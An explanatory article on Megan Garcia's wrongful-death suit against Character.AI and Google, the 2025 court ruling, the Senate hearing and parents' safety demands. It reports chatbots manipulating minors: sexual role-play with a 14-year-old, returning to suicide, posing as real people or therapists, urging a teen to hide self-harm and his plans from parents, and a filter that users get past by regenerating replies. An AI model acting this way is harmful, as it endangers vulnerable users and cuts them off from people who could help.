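# Megan Garcia's campaign for child safety on AI chatbots, before and after the Character.AI settlement

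## Who is Megan Garcia, and what did her lawsuit claim?

Megan Garcia is a lawyer with her own firm in Orlando, Florida, who campaigns for limits on the chatbots that technology companies offer to children. She founded the Blessed Mother Family Foundation, which raises awareness of the potential dangers of chatbots, according to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*. Her eldest son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide on February 28, 2024, aged 14, after about ten months of conversation with characters on Character.AI, an AI chat and role-playing app. In October 2024 she filed a wrongful-death suit against Character Technologies (the app's maker), its two founders and Google, claiming that they were at fault for his death. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, Garcia (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that she was the first person in the United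 States to bring such a suit against an AI company over a suicide. The case settled in January 2026, before trial.

The characters on the app are companion chatbots, which are built to hold an ongoing, human-like relationship with the user, often in the role of a character. *Facing teen suicide suits, Character.AI rolls out safety measures* (2024), an AFP report in the Jordan Times, lists conversation, entertainment and emotional support as the purposes of such products.

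### Sewell Setzer's last year

No jury evaluated the public account of Sewell's last year. It comes from his mother's testimony, saved chats, and her lawyers' court papers, which also drew on his journal and a police report.

In sworn testimony printed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), Garcia described her son as a quiet, gentle boy who was easy to raise and had wanted as a child to build rockets and invent communication by hologram. In the *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024), her lawyers at the Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law Project allege that he began using Character.AI on April 14, 2023, two weeks after his fourteenth birthday. By May or June he was spending more and more time alone in his room, and he quit the junior varsity basketball team. He slept too little, received six citations for lateness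 at school, and looked for old devices to use when his parents took his phone. Late in the year he began paying the app's $9.99 monthly fee with a cash card meant for snacks.

His parents found him a therapist, who saw him five times in November and December 2023, diagnosed anxiety and disruptive mood disorder, and recommended less time on social media. Neither the therapist nor the parents knew about the chatbots, according to the complaint. Garcia told the ABA Journal that she discovered the relationship only after her son's death. *A Teen in Love With a Chatbot Killed Himself* (Barron, 2025) reports that her first thought on the night he died was of drugs.

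Her lawyers rely heavily on this order of events to argue that the app caused the decline. The timing suggests this, but a boy may also turn to an app because he is already unhappy, and the dates alone cannot show which explanation is right.

The saved chats are firmer evidence, at least of what Sewell and the software wrote to each other. He talked mostly with characters from *Game of Thrones*, especially Daenerys Targaryen, whom he called Dany. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025), which ruled on whether the suit could go ahead, includes one exchange. Sewell wrote that he was meaningless in a cruel world, but that he would keep living and trying to get back to her. The chatbot asked him to stay faithful and not to "entertain the romantic or sexual interests of other women." Other chats contain sexual role-play, which the lawyers allege the chatbots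 initiated even though he had mentioned his age. They also allege that when he told the Daenerys character about suicidal thoughts, the chatbot repeatedly returned to the subject.

According to the complaint, users could rewrite a chatbot's reply, and the word "edited" would then appear beneath it. Some of the records of Sewell's chats carry that mark, and his mother's lawyers could not tell what the original replies had been.

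On February 23, 2024, after he got in trouble with a teacher, his parents took his phone, planning to keep it until the end of the school year. He wrote in his journal that he could not stop thinking about Dany. Five days later he found the phone. In his last messages in the chat record, he promised to come home to her and asked what she would say if he could do so right now. The chatbot replied, "please do my sweet king." He died shortly afterwards. Garcia's lawyers read the exchange as encouragement to die. The reply does not mention death, and a program continuing a love scene could have produced it without detecting any danger. A jury might have seen that as an excuse for the company or as the defect Garcia complained of. She has not seen everything he wrote that night, because the company claimed some of the messages as trade secrets.

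The sources disagree about whether Sewell thought the chatbot Dany was real. His mother's lawyers allege that, like many children his age, he lacked the maturity to understand that it was not. In the *New York Times* report *Can A.I. Be Blamed for a Teen's Suicide?*, Roose (2024) calls the chatbot Sewell's closest friend but writes that he knew it was not a person. Roose's account weakens the claim that the company deceived Sewell, but it does not rule out the harm Garcia describes, because people can depend on a character they know is fictional.

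### How Character.AI worked

Every character on the app ran on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Character Technologies launched the service on the web in September 2022 and later released a phone app. To make a character, a user filled in a form with a name, a tagline, a description of up to 500 characters, a greeting, and a longer "definition", usually made of sample dialogue. The creator could make the character public but could not read other people's chats with it.

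The creator wrote the character's greeting, and the model generated all of the character's later lines using the form, the user's self-description and the conversation so far. Because its replies drew on earlier messages, a character could seem to know the user. The company advertised AIs that could "hear you, understand you, and remember you."

The form influenced what the model wrote but did not fully control it. Garcia's lawyers had a tester create a character with the instruction that she would never kiss anyone, and after a few exchanges the character kissed the tester. A federal statute known as Section 230 shields websites from most suits over what their users post, so the lawyers wanted to establish that the company's model, not another user, had written the words Sewell read.

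Several features made the characters seem human. Three dots appeared before each reply, as they do when a person is typing. Replies included stutters and sounds such as "Uhm", and users could give a character a voice. Users saw a reminder in small type that everything characters said was made up, but the characters often contradicted it. When a tester whose stated age was 13 asked a character called "Mental Health Helper" whether it was a real doctor, it replied that it was a real person and not a bot. The plaintiff's side ran these tests for about two hours in all, months after Sewell's death. The tests show what the app could produce but give little idea of how often.

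The app was rated for ages 12 and over until about July 2024, when the rating rose to 17. Character.AI had almost no age assurance in Sewell's time, meaning ways to establish a user's age, such as estimating it or checking an identity document. The lawyers' tester opened an account by entering a birth date exactly thirteen years before that day. Fox Business' *Leading AI company to ban kids from chatbots* reported that the company later built a model to estimate users' ages and combined it with outside tools.

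### The October 2024 complaint

Garcia filed her lawsuit in the federal court in Orlando on October 22, 2024. She named Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, Google, and Google's parent company Alphabet as defendants, but later dropped Alphabet from the suit.

The lawsuit named Google because of its ties to the app's founders. Shazeer and De Freitas had worked at Google as engineers on a conversational model called LaMDA. Google refused to release it in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies, and the two men left that November to start their own company. In May 2023 the company agreed a deal to use Google's cloud computing, including the specialised chips on which its model ran. In August 2024 Google licensed the model in a $2.7 billion deal and hired both founders back. The lawyers therefore called Google a co-creator of the app and alleged that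 it had let the founders do at their own company what Google's rules forbade. The last allegation was an inference, pleaded "on information and belief", which lawyers say when they expect to prove something but cannot yet document it.

The suit had eleven counts and centred on product liability, the law that holds a maker responsible for harm from a product's defective design or missing warnings. Under strict product liability, the injured party does not have to show that the maker was careless.

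Garcia alleged that the company had trained its model on data full of sexual and self-harm material, tuned it to seem human, and released it to children without adequate guardrails. Her lawyers argued that the company could have made the product safer, for example by restricting the app to adults, offering parental controls (settings that let a parent limit or monitor a child's use), or removing the human-like features. She also alleged that the company had promoted the app as fit for children without warning of dangers it knew about, and that she would have kept her son off it had she known.

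In her negligence counts, Garcia argued that these failures were careless and that the defendants had also broken Florida's law against the online sexual exploitation of minors. She accused them of deception under the state's consumer-protection statute because characters posed as real people and as licensed therapists. Sewell had used at least two characters that presented themselves as mental-health professionals. Other counts covered the fees and personal data the defendants had taken from him, the emotional distress they had caused, and the loss of his companionship. Besides money, she asked the court to order content filters, limits on the use of children's data, a warning that the app was unsuitable for minors, and the deletion of models built on improperly obtained data.

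Matthew Bergman, one of Garcia's lawyers, said in ABC News' *An AI chatbot pushed a teen to kill himself* that he believed Sewell would be alive if not for Character.AI. Meetali Jain, director of the Tech Justice Law Project, said in a press release from the group that "the deception is by design."

Character.AI first responded on October 23, writing on X that it was "heartbroken by the tragic loss of one of our users." The post linked to new safety features, which included a response to keywords related to suicide, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations*. A spokesperson told ABC News that the company did not comment on pending litigation.

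Character.AI moved to dismiss the lawsuit in January 2025, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* analysed the motion at the time. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output because users have a right to receive it, that the app was a service and not a product, and that it had no legal duty to prevent a suicide. Google added that it had neither made nor distributed the app and was only an investor and a supplier. The defence had some basis in precedent. American courts had rejected claims by parents who blamed a death or an injury on a video game, and *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page from the free-speech organisation FIRE, says the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. The defendants' lawyers also warned of a "chilling effect" on the AI industry, according to an Associated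 Press report carried by the Free Speech Center.

### The May 2025 ruling

Judge Anne Conway signed her order on May 20, 2025, and the court entered it the next day. On a motion to dismiss, a judge decides whether the law would give the plaintiff a remedy if everything she alleges were true. Conway therefore assumed Garcia's allegations were true and did not decide whether Character.AI had caused Sewell's death.

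The judge let almost all of the claims proceed. She permanently dismissed only the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress, because Florida law usually requires offensive physical contact and because the conduct was aimed at Sewell, not his mother. She rejected Garcia's theory that the company owed a duty of care because it had something like custody of its users, but she found a duty under the principle that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others and can control it must take precautions. She did not decide whether her court had jurisdiction over the two founders, who live in California, and gave Garcia time to gather evidence on that question.

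Google remained a defendant on two legal theories. It might be liable as a component maker, since Garcia alleged that the underlying model originated at Google and could not have run without Google's chips. It might also be liable for aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrong. If the allegations were true, Google's internal research on the dangers of its models was enough to make that knowledge plausible.

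It was harder to decide whether an app is a product. Courts generally refuse to treat ideas and words as products, and the order cites a failed suit over the game *Dungeons & Dragons*. But in 2022 a Florida court had treated the Lyft app as a product when a person hit by a Lyft driver blamed the app for distracting the driver. Conway found that Garcia complained both about content, which was what the characters wrote about sex and suicide, and about design, which included the missing age checks, the lack of a way to report trouble, the human mannerisms and the inability to exclude indecent material. Conway held that the app is a product for claims that arise from defects in the app, but not for claims that arise from ideas or expressions within it.

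The judge linked the app's design to its messages by reasoning that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. A trial would have relied heavily on that link, because Garcia says a series of messages led her son to his death, and some features, such as a typed stutter, are both design choices and text.

The speech question drew the most attention. Conway accepted that Character Technologies could invoke its users' rights, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller assert the rights of its young male customers. The company then had to show that the chatbot's output is speech. Its lawyers compared the chatbot to video games and social media, which the First Amendment protects. Conway replied that what mattered was how a chatbot resembles those media, which the defendants had not explained. Games are protected because they communicate ideas. She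 also cited a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company that hands its moderation decisions to a language model has made any expressive choice. The chatbot's output seemed closer to that case "at this stage of the litigation", so Conway was "not prepared to hold" that it was speech.

The judge denied the company's request for early dismissal because it had not supported its argument well enough, but she did not rule that chatbot output lacks First Amendment protection. She cited a decision in which another judge of her court had declined to dismiss allegations on an unsettled point so early in a case. Her order does not bind other courts. Character Technologies could have raised the defence again later, with evidence about how people shape what the model writes, and she or an appeals court could have agreed, but the case settled before anyone had to decide.

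Summaries of the order often overstate it. The law firm Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) has a typical headline. It is true in a narrow sense, since Conway noted that a chatbot is not a person and has no constitutional rights of its own, but the dispute was over users' rights, and the company won the preliminary point on those. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*, by Garcia's own lawyers at Tech Justice Law, says the judge concluded that chatbot outputs lack the human intent that speech requires, but Conway only raised that as a doubt. Garcia was more careful before the Senate, where she said that the court had "so far rejected" the company's arguments.

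FIRE called the judge's First Amendment analysis "cursory" and pointed out that defendants have no automatic right to an immediate appeal when a court refuses to dismiss a case, which leaves them litigating under a ruling they think is wrong. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, expected the order to prompt more suits and suggested that early wins like this might give plaintiffs false hope. His caution is fair, since Garcia had not yet proved her claims, but she had gained access to the defendants' evidence and the prospect of a jury trial.

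The surviving claims rest on Florida law, so suits like hers are vulnerable to federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject. When Conway ruled, Republicans in Congress were proposing a moratorium on state AI laws, and Goldman thought that whether it would restrain such litigation would depend on its final wording. In the list of requests she gave the Senate four months later, Garcia first asked Congress to protect state product-liability and consumer-protection laws.

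## How did she take the case to the public and to the Senate?

Garcia had never heard of Character.AI until the day after her son died, when a detective told her it was the last app he had open. Barron reports that she spent the next two months investigating his life online. The family had linked Sewell's Apple account to her email, so she could reset his password, open his Character.AI profile and recover some of the chats. In May 2024, five months before the suit, she contacted Jain, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Social media on steroids* (2026).

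### The first interviews

Garcia hesitated to sue publicly because it meant letting strangers read her 14-year-old son Sewell's journal and sexual messages. "I deliberated for months if I should share his story," she said in People's *Why Grieving Family Went Public with Teen's Addiction to AI Bot*, because she was still his mother and wanted to protect him. She took three months off from her law practice, during which she could not sleep or eat. She decided to speak because she believed Sewell had done nothing wrong and wanted to put the app "on the radar of parents" who could look through their children's phones.

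The interviews began in the week of the filing. On October 24, 2024, the journalist Laurie Segall discussed the case in *When the "Person" Abusing Your Child is a Chatbot* (2024), an episode of Center for Humane Technology's podcast. Segall had followed the case for months and had interviewed Garcia for her own show. People magazine and CNN also interviewed Garcia that autumn. In January 2025, Garcia and Jain were guests on *Is a Chatbot Responsible for her Son's Death?* (2025), an episode of the podcast Machines Like Us.

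From the beginning, Garcia both warned parents and accused the company. A week after the filing, she told CNN she wanted parents to understand that the app's designers had released it "without proper guardrails, safety measures or testing" and had built it to keep children addicted. Her complaint was also about a defective product. Over the following year, her emphasis shifted from what parents could do to what the company had done. In the People interview, she suggested that a parent checking a phone might prevent the next death. In her opening statement to the Senate eleven months later, she didn't ask parents to do anything and talked almost entirely about what the company had built and why.

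Early on, several mothers told Garcia that they had found Character.AI on their children's computers and tried to block it, but the children had reached it on friends' phones or through gaps in a school firewall. She took this as a sign of how addictive the app was. It also gave her reason to doubt that warnings would be enough, since parents could know about the danger and try to block the app but still fail. That left the company best placed to keep children out.

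Garcia kept warning parents. In November 2025, she said in the BBC's *A predator in your home* that the app was like having "a predator or a stranger in your home", but more dangerous because children often hide it. Character.AI had just announced that it would stop users under 18 from chatting with its characters. Garcia welcomed the change in the BBC interview, but she told NBC News that it came "about three years too late" and that the company should never have released chatbots to children without proper safeguards. Character.AI told the BBC that it denied the allegations in her lawsuit.

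### The chatbots that imitated Sewell

On March 19, 2025, shortly before Sewell would have turned sixteen, Garcia discovered that Character.AI was hosting a chatbot of him. Her lawyers found several more through a simple search on the app, according to *A mother suing Google and a chatbot site over her son's suicide* (Nolan, 2025). The chatbots used his name and photograph. One of their automated messages told the user to get out of his room because he was talking to his AI girlfriend, and another read "help me."

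In *Google-Backed Chatbot Platform Caught Hosting AI Impersonations of 14-Year-Old User*, Harrison Dupré counted at least four such characters. Four users had made them from accounts listed as belonging to minors. One creator called the character a tribute and wrote a profile asking whether the user could "free him from C.AI." The lawyers said users could also call a chatbot that imitated Sewell's voice. Jain tried one and asked how he felt about his family missing him. She told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism the chatbot replied that he missed them too, but thought he could help more people "in this consciousness."

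Character.AI deleted the characters and said they broke its terms of service. A spokesperson said that users create hundreds of thousands of characters a day and that the company was constantly extending a blocklist meant to prevent such characters. In October 2024 the family of Jennifer Crecente, a young woman murdered in 2006, had already found a chatbot of her on the platform, and the BBC had reported others based on two dead British teenagers, Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey. Five months later, Character.AI's filters still did not block the name of a boy whose mother was suing the company.

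Garcia said that seeing the characters traumatised her again. She asked how anyone could trust the company to make safe products for children if it could not keep "a chatbot of my dead child" off its platform. This complaint differed from the one in her lawsuit, which blamed the company's model for the words Sewell read. Here, users had chosen the name and picture, and the company had failed to moderate them. But people could understand this failure without settling what had caused a death, and the company agreed that the characters should not have been there.

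### A second family sues

On December 9, 2024, seven weeks after Garcia filed her complaint, her lawyers sued the same defendants in a Texas federal court on behalf of a mother from East Texas. The court papers call the mother A.F. and her 17-year-old son J.F., and a second Texas family joined the suit on behalf of an 11-year-old. J.F. was alive, so the suit did not claim wrongful death, but it relied on the same theory of product liability. The lawyers asked the court to take the app offline until the defendants showed they had fixed it. They argued that Character.AI should have known its product could become addictive and worsen anxiety and depression, as Allyn (2024) reported for NPR.

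In *Testimony of A.F.*, her statement to the Senate, A.F. (2025) wrote that Garcia "gave me the courage to start my own court fight." The two women's shared lawyers and the short interval between their lawsuits fit that account. Jain estimates that about 250 people have contacted her organisation about harm they attribute to chatbots since Garcia first did.

A.F. stayed anonymous until the Senate hearing of September 2025, where she testified as "Jane Doe". Her son, who is autistic, downloaded Character.AI in 2023. She said he had been a sociable boy who hugged her every night while she cooked, but within months he had panic attacks, stopped eating and washing, lost 20 pounds and began to harm himself. When she took his phone to look for an explanation, he attacked her. She found months of chats on it. In one, a character said it had harmed itself and was telling him because it loved him.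 In others, characters blamed his parents, advised him not to show them his injuries, and mocked the family's Christian faith. One suggested that killing his parents would be understandable because they limited his screen time. At the time of the hearing he was living in a residential treatment centre.

Doe testified that her son had never harmed himself before, and that when she compared dates, his first injuries coincided with the chat in which the character described its own self-harm. Her account is more specific than that of Garcia's lawyers, who describe a general decline over many months, but it rests on one parent's reconstruction of the timeline.

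Doe also answered a question Garcia was often asked, which was why the parents had not prevented it. She and her husband had set screen-time limits, turned on parental controls and kept their son off social media. A psychologist they consulted told them that it was only a chatbot and not real. In written answers published by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), her lawyers said she had given up her anonymity to help parents who did not yet understand the technology, a reason much like the one Garcia had given a year earlier. They added that companies should not be able to push the job of "childproofing their products onto parents so easily."

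Doe is almost certainly Mandi Furniss, who later campaigned under her own name. Good Morning America's *AI chatbot dangers* (2025) describes Furniss as a Texas mother of four whose autistic son lost 20 pounds, and identifies her lawyer as Matthew Bergman, who also represents Doe. At the hearing, Garcia called the previous speaker, Doe, "Mandy". Senator Richard Blumenthal, who sat on the panel, gives the clearest confirmation. In his office's *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots*, he names the parents who came forward at the hearing as Matthew Raine, Megan Garcia and "Mandy Furniss".

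### The Senate hearing

Before the hearing, two Democratic senators, Alex Padilla and Peter Welch, had written to Character.AI and the makers of two similar companion chatbot apps about the risks to vulnerable users. CNN's report on the letter mentioned Garcia's suit. Character.AI replied that it welcomed working with lawmakers.

The Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism held a hearing on September 16, 2025, chaired by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. It was the first major hearing by US lawmakers on the safety of AI chatbots, according to *US Senate Hearing On 'Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots'* (Lima-Strong, 2025). Seven senators from both parties attended. Five witnesses testified under oath: Doe, Garcia, Matthew Raine, Robbie Torney of the children's media group Common Sense Media, and Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association. Torney and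 Prinstein presented test results and research on adolescents to argue that the three families' experiences were not isolated.

Garcia began her five minutes by saying that chatbots designed to seem human and win her son's trust had sexually groomed him for months. She then said that when he confided suicidal thoughts, the chatbot never told him that it was not human and that he should talk to someone who was. The platform, she said, also had no way to alert an adult.

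Chats that journalists have since published complicate this part of her testimony. Barron reports that in September 2023, when Sewell wrote of suicide to a character posing as a therapist, it urged him not to act and suggested that he talk to family or friends or contact a hotline. People adds that the Daenerys character once discouraged him from harming himself, though it had also asked whether he had a plan. Garcia's statement may be literally true, since neither report describes a character admitting that it was software. But the app pointed him towards help at least once, so her complaint that no adult ever heard about it is the stronger one.

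Garcia then argued that the companies "knew exactly what they were doing." She relied on podcasts in which Shazeer said that he had wanted to launch as fast as possible and that the product was meant to replace "your mom", not Google. In her written testimony she said he bragged about this, but at the hearing she said he had joked. Although his remarks are good evidence of haste, they are poor evidence that anyone foresaw a child's death.

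Better evidence on that point appeared five weeks later, when Barron reported that suicide had been a major worry on the Google team where Shazeer and De Freitas built their earlier chatbot. Engineers could correct the chatbot's answers to explicit questions, but they found it much harder to handle the indirect way suicidal people often speak. The team's head of safety wrote a memo on how the model should respond to such users, and later joined the founders at Character.AI. The company therefore employed someone who had studied this danger, which makes it harder to call the risk unforeseeable, though it does not prove that the founders expected their own app to cause such harm.

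Garcia then said that companies and their investors had understood for years that "capturing our children's emotional dependence means market dominance." For that reason, she said, they gave chatbots human mannerisms, made them echo a child's feelings and had them remember personal details. She argued that an adult who had sent Sewell the same sexual messages would be in prison, while the company defended them as a product feature and as protected speech. She ended by asking Congress to act on chatbots as it had on tobacco, cars without seat belts and unsafe toys. Those are all physical goods, whose makers cannot claim to be publishing speech, and whether the company could make that claim was still in dispute in her own case.

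Matthew Raine spoke next, with his wife Maria sitting behind him. Their son Adam died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16, after months of conversation with ChatGPT, OpenAI's general-purpose chatbot. His parents had thought of it as a study tool. Raine said it turned from a homework helper into a confidant and then a "suicide coach". It told Adam that it knew him better than his brother did, and it offered to write his suicide note. When Adam wrote that he wanted his family to find a sign of what he was planning and stop him, ChatGPT asked him to keep it hidden and to let their conversation be "the first place where someone actually sees you." Raine told Hawley he believes a different answer would have saved his son.

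Raine also testified that ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times more often than Adam had. The count doesn't distinguish encouragement from attempts to help, so it is less damaging to OpenAI than the individual replies. Senator Amy Klobuchar noted from Raine's written testimony that ChatGPT had referred Adam to a suicide hotline several times.

Raine's testimony widened the issue beyond apps for role-play with invented characters, like the one Garcia and Doe had described. His son Adam had been using ChatGPT, one of the most widely used programs in the world. Raine accused OpenAI of squeezing months of safety testing for GPT-4o, the model Adam used, into one week to beat its competitors. He also argued that the company could block conversations about self-harm, because ChatGPT already refused to discuss some sensitive political topics.

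OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had published a statement on teenage safety that morning. The company planned to let parents set hours when their teenagers could not use ChatGPT and to restrict conversations with teenagers about suicide and self-harm, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Hawley held up a copy of the statement and said such companies could not be trusted to do the right thing.

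### The senators' questions

Dick Durbin of Illinois, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked what a caring parent should look for. Garcia said that, besides becoming isolated and having trouble at school, her son had lost interest in hiking, fishing and playing with his little brothers. Prinstein said that some of the changes the parents described were early signs of depression, for which a family should see a professional at once. Sewell's therapist never learned of the chatbots, and Garcia told Durbin that she now speaks to every pediatrician and therapist she meets so that they can start screening for chatbot use.

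Durbin did not think vigilance would be enough. He recalled his long fight with the tobacco industry, during which, by his account, smoking among schoolchildren had fallen from 25 percent to under 5 percent. He said of the chatbot companies, "if you put a price on this conduct, it'll change." Blumenthal compared a chatbot to a car with defective brakes whose maker blames the driver for hitting a tree. Garcia had made the same argument in court.

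Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, asked Garcia whether she thought that imitating human relationships made chatbots more addictive to children, and that parents should have a right to know that a child is using one and whether the conversations show danger. Garcia answered "Yes, I do" to both questions but added no evidence. When Klobuchar asked why companies let chatbots send sexual messages to minors, Garcia said she believed it was for engagement, since teenagers are curious about sex and the subject can keep them talking for hours. Klobuchar closed by asking whether anyone on the panel wanted to prevent states from regulating AI. Garcia and Raine said no, and nobody spoke in favour.

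Garcia's explanation is plausible, but the hearing produced no document showing that Character.AI had made such a choice. Hawley instead displayed leaked guidelines from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, which permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. He acknowledged that this was a different company but called it "the same policy", and Garcia agreed, although Meta's guidelines cannot show what Character.AI's policy was.

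No one from the companies was there to object. Hawley said he had invited them and had personally asked Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to come or send someone. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, twice read out her office telephone number for Zuckerberg to call and suggested a subpoena if he did not.

The companies' absence also affected the record. Doe testified that Character.AI had tried to move her case into forced arbitration, in which a contract term sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and that it relied on a contract capping its liability at $100. Hawley asked whether the company had "offered you 100 bucks". She agreed, and Blackburn later repeated it as an offer. Doe's written statement describes a limit on damages and mentions no offer, a difference that a company lawyer would have pointed out. The Little Apple Post (2025) reported that Character.AI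 responded only afterwards, with a statement expressing sympathy.

### After the hearing

Two days later, on September 18, Hawley asked Character.AI, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Snap, the maker of Snapchat, to hand over all their communications about their chatbot policies by October 17, according to his office's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025). He had opened an inquiry into Meta alone the month before, and said the new testimony had led him to widen it. In his letter, he accused the companies of following social media in pursuing engagement at the expense of child safety. He also allowed them to negotiate confidentiality for sensitive material, so the documents might not have become public even if the companies had complied fully.

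On October 28 Senator Hawley held a news conference to introduce the GUARD Act, his bill to bar AI companion chatbots for users under 18. Parents attended, according to his office's *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025). Garcia spoke there, and Fox News' *Mother pushes for online safety after son dies by suicide* covered the Texas family's story alongside hers, this time naming Mandi Furniss.

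## What changes to chatbots did she and other parents demand?

Garcia set out her demands most fully in the weeks after the hearing, when Senator Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat on the subcommittee, sent the parents written questions. He asked when a company should step in to stop a dangerous conversation, how it should notify parents, and why existing parental controls were failing. Garcia wrote that she was a parent, not an expert, and she thought the companies should have to answer such questions. In a footnote, she compared herself to parents who lose children because a car had no emergency brake and then have to explain how to design one.

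The Senate Judiciary Committee published answers from both Garcia and Doe. Garcia's lawyers, Jain and Bergman, signed both sets, and most of the wording is identical. The two documents are therefore better evidence of what the legal team wanted than of two mothers independently reaching the same view. The differences between the parents are clearer in what they said at the hearing.

### Testing before release

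Garcia wanted companies to test chatbots before release for their capacity to facilitate death or violence and for risks to young users' development. A company that could not show its chatbot was safe on both counts would have to keep it off the market. If the chatbot was already released, the company should recall it, as the maker of any other harmful consumer product would.

Doe asked for "third-party certification" of AI products before companies released them to children. According to the America First Policy Institute's *Child Safety Through Parental Authority*, her family had set Apple's parental controls to block any app rated above 12+. Character.AI had a 12+ rating, so the controls let it through. Doe told the senators that she would have been more cautious if she had known the rating was wrong. A reliable outside rating would have made the controls more effective.

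Raine's single demand in *Written Testimony* (2025) was narrower and more urgent. He wanted OpenAI to guarantee that ChatGPT was safe or withdraw GPT-4o that day. A month later, in *Questions for the Record*, he called on Congress to require safety testing, penalize companies that gamble with children's lives, and have Altman testify about whether he believes GPT-4o is safe.

No test could provide the guarantee Raine wanted, because a chatbot can write endlessly varied replies in conversations that last for months. Testing can estimate how often it fails but cannot prove that it never will. People also disagree about what counts as failure. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the technology think tank ITIF, argues that "harm" is subjective and warns that a vague legal duty to prevent it would bring frivolous lawsuits and lead companies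 to restrict helpful material on mental health, eating disorders and sexuality.

Yet ITIF praises a Utah law on mental-health chatbots under which licensed therapists help develop them and testing must ensure that they pose no greater risk than therapy with a human. A company could pass or fail a test like that, and it would give Garcia much of what she asked for. A recall is harder to defend because it takes the product away from adults who use it without trouble. Raine seemed willing to accept that. He told the senators that he would not want a chatbot to talk to a 20-year-old the way it had talked to his son.

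Garcia also asked Congress to force companies to release their research, because companies know what their products do and parents do not. She did not specify which research. A company could object that its studies contain trade secrets, and having to publish bad findings might discourage it from looking for them. But if companies can choose what to release, they may withhold evidence of harm. Hawley said at the hearing that two whistleblowers had accused Meta the week before of suppressing studies that showed harm to children. ITIF wants Congress to fund research on how companion chatbots affect children. That research would not depend on companies' willingness to look for harm, but outside researchers would still need access to the companies' chat records.

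### Self-harm and the copyright comparison

Developers already use tools that detect when a user is trying to make a chatbot break the company's content rules or produce text that might infringe copyright. Garcia argued that they could use similar tools to detect talk of suicide and self-harm. She believed they had not done so because they could be sued over copyright but assumed they could not be sued over a user's death. If the chatbots were not recalled, she wanted companies to treat self-harm at least as strictly as copyright and to stop chatbots from continuing conversations about it from one session to the next.

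Raine wanted a simpler rule, writing that ChatGPT should not discuss self-harm with minors, "period." He saw no benefit that could justify the risk, and he thought these conversations replaced ones with people who could intervene.

The comparison with copyright is technically weak. A copyright filter can check a reply against a known text, but no such text exists for the many ways a teenager might hint at wanting to die. Google's engineers had struggled with this kind of indirect language years earlier. In Northeastern University's *ChatGPT is getting parental controls after a teen died by suicide*, research scientist Annika Schoene says most language models are "not good at detecting risk beyond limited keywords."

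Garcia's point about incentives is stronger. Raine testified that OpenAI had flagged his son's messages internally for self-harm and suicide but had not called the parents or the authorities. In later written answers, he said only that the family believes the company's systems were flagging the chats. If he is right, the software detected the danger, but the company had no procedure for acting on it.

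Garcia said Character.AI's existing filter was not an intervention. When the filter rejects a reply, the app hides it and shows a notice that the reply may violate the company's terms, but the conversation stays open. The child can press return to get another reply, which may get past the filter. Her lawyers say that children can keep doing this until something harmful appears, and that other families' complaints describe very young children receiving sexual content this way.

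When a filter checks replies one at a time and allows unlimited attempts, each attempt is another chance for it to miss a harmful reply. For example, if every new reply were harmful and the filter had a 90 percent chance of catching each one, independently of the others, a child who made ten attempts would have about a 65 percent chance of seeing at least one harmful reply. These numbers are invented, and in practice many of the new replies would be harmless. Garcia called the filter "a measure designed to look like intervention" that keeps users on the app.

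Garcia conceded that immediately ending a conversation about suicide "could make a person in crisis feel worse." She said companies should make sure their products do not engage in such exchanges in the first place. This does not fully answer the concern, because a teenager can bring up suicide however the chatbot is designed, and the chatbot then has to respond somehow.

Schoene suggests a compromise in which a chatbot could decline to discuss the subject and restate its role, without adding the leading question that often keeps a conversation going. An opinion article in Psychiatric Times (2025), which supports several of the parents' demands, proposes requiring companies to transfer users in crisis to a human. That would address the objection better than Garcia's reply does, if someone is available to take over.

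ITIF would let some chatbots continue conversations about self-harm. It wants more restrictions on general-purpose chatbots not built to handle suicidal thoughts, and fewer on chatbots that meet professional standards for mental-health care. It notes that more than half of rural America has a shortage of mental-health professionals, and cites a study in which one in eight adolescents used chatbots for mental-health advice. Raine's rule would keep ChatGPT from discussing self-harm with minors even if OpenAI could show that these discussions helped them.

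### Memory and human-like design

Many chatbots save personal facts about a user and draw on them in later conversations. Garcia wanted companies to stop storing anything about a user's mental health or medical conditions, because such "stored memories" let a chatbot tailor its replies to a child's private troubles. She also criticised companies for making chatbot conversations feel as much as possible like private chats with another living being. She believed these choices had fuelled her son's isolation, anger and emotional pain.

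The ban on mental-health records conflicts with her other demands. To stop a chatbot from returning to self-harm over several sessions, a company has to keep some record that the subject came up. A workable ban might let the company keep a restricted safety record but not let the chatbot use it to personalise replies. That would address the use of memory she objected to, but in her written answers she ruled out storing the information at all.

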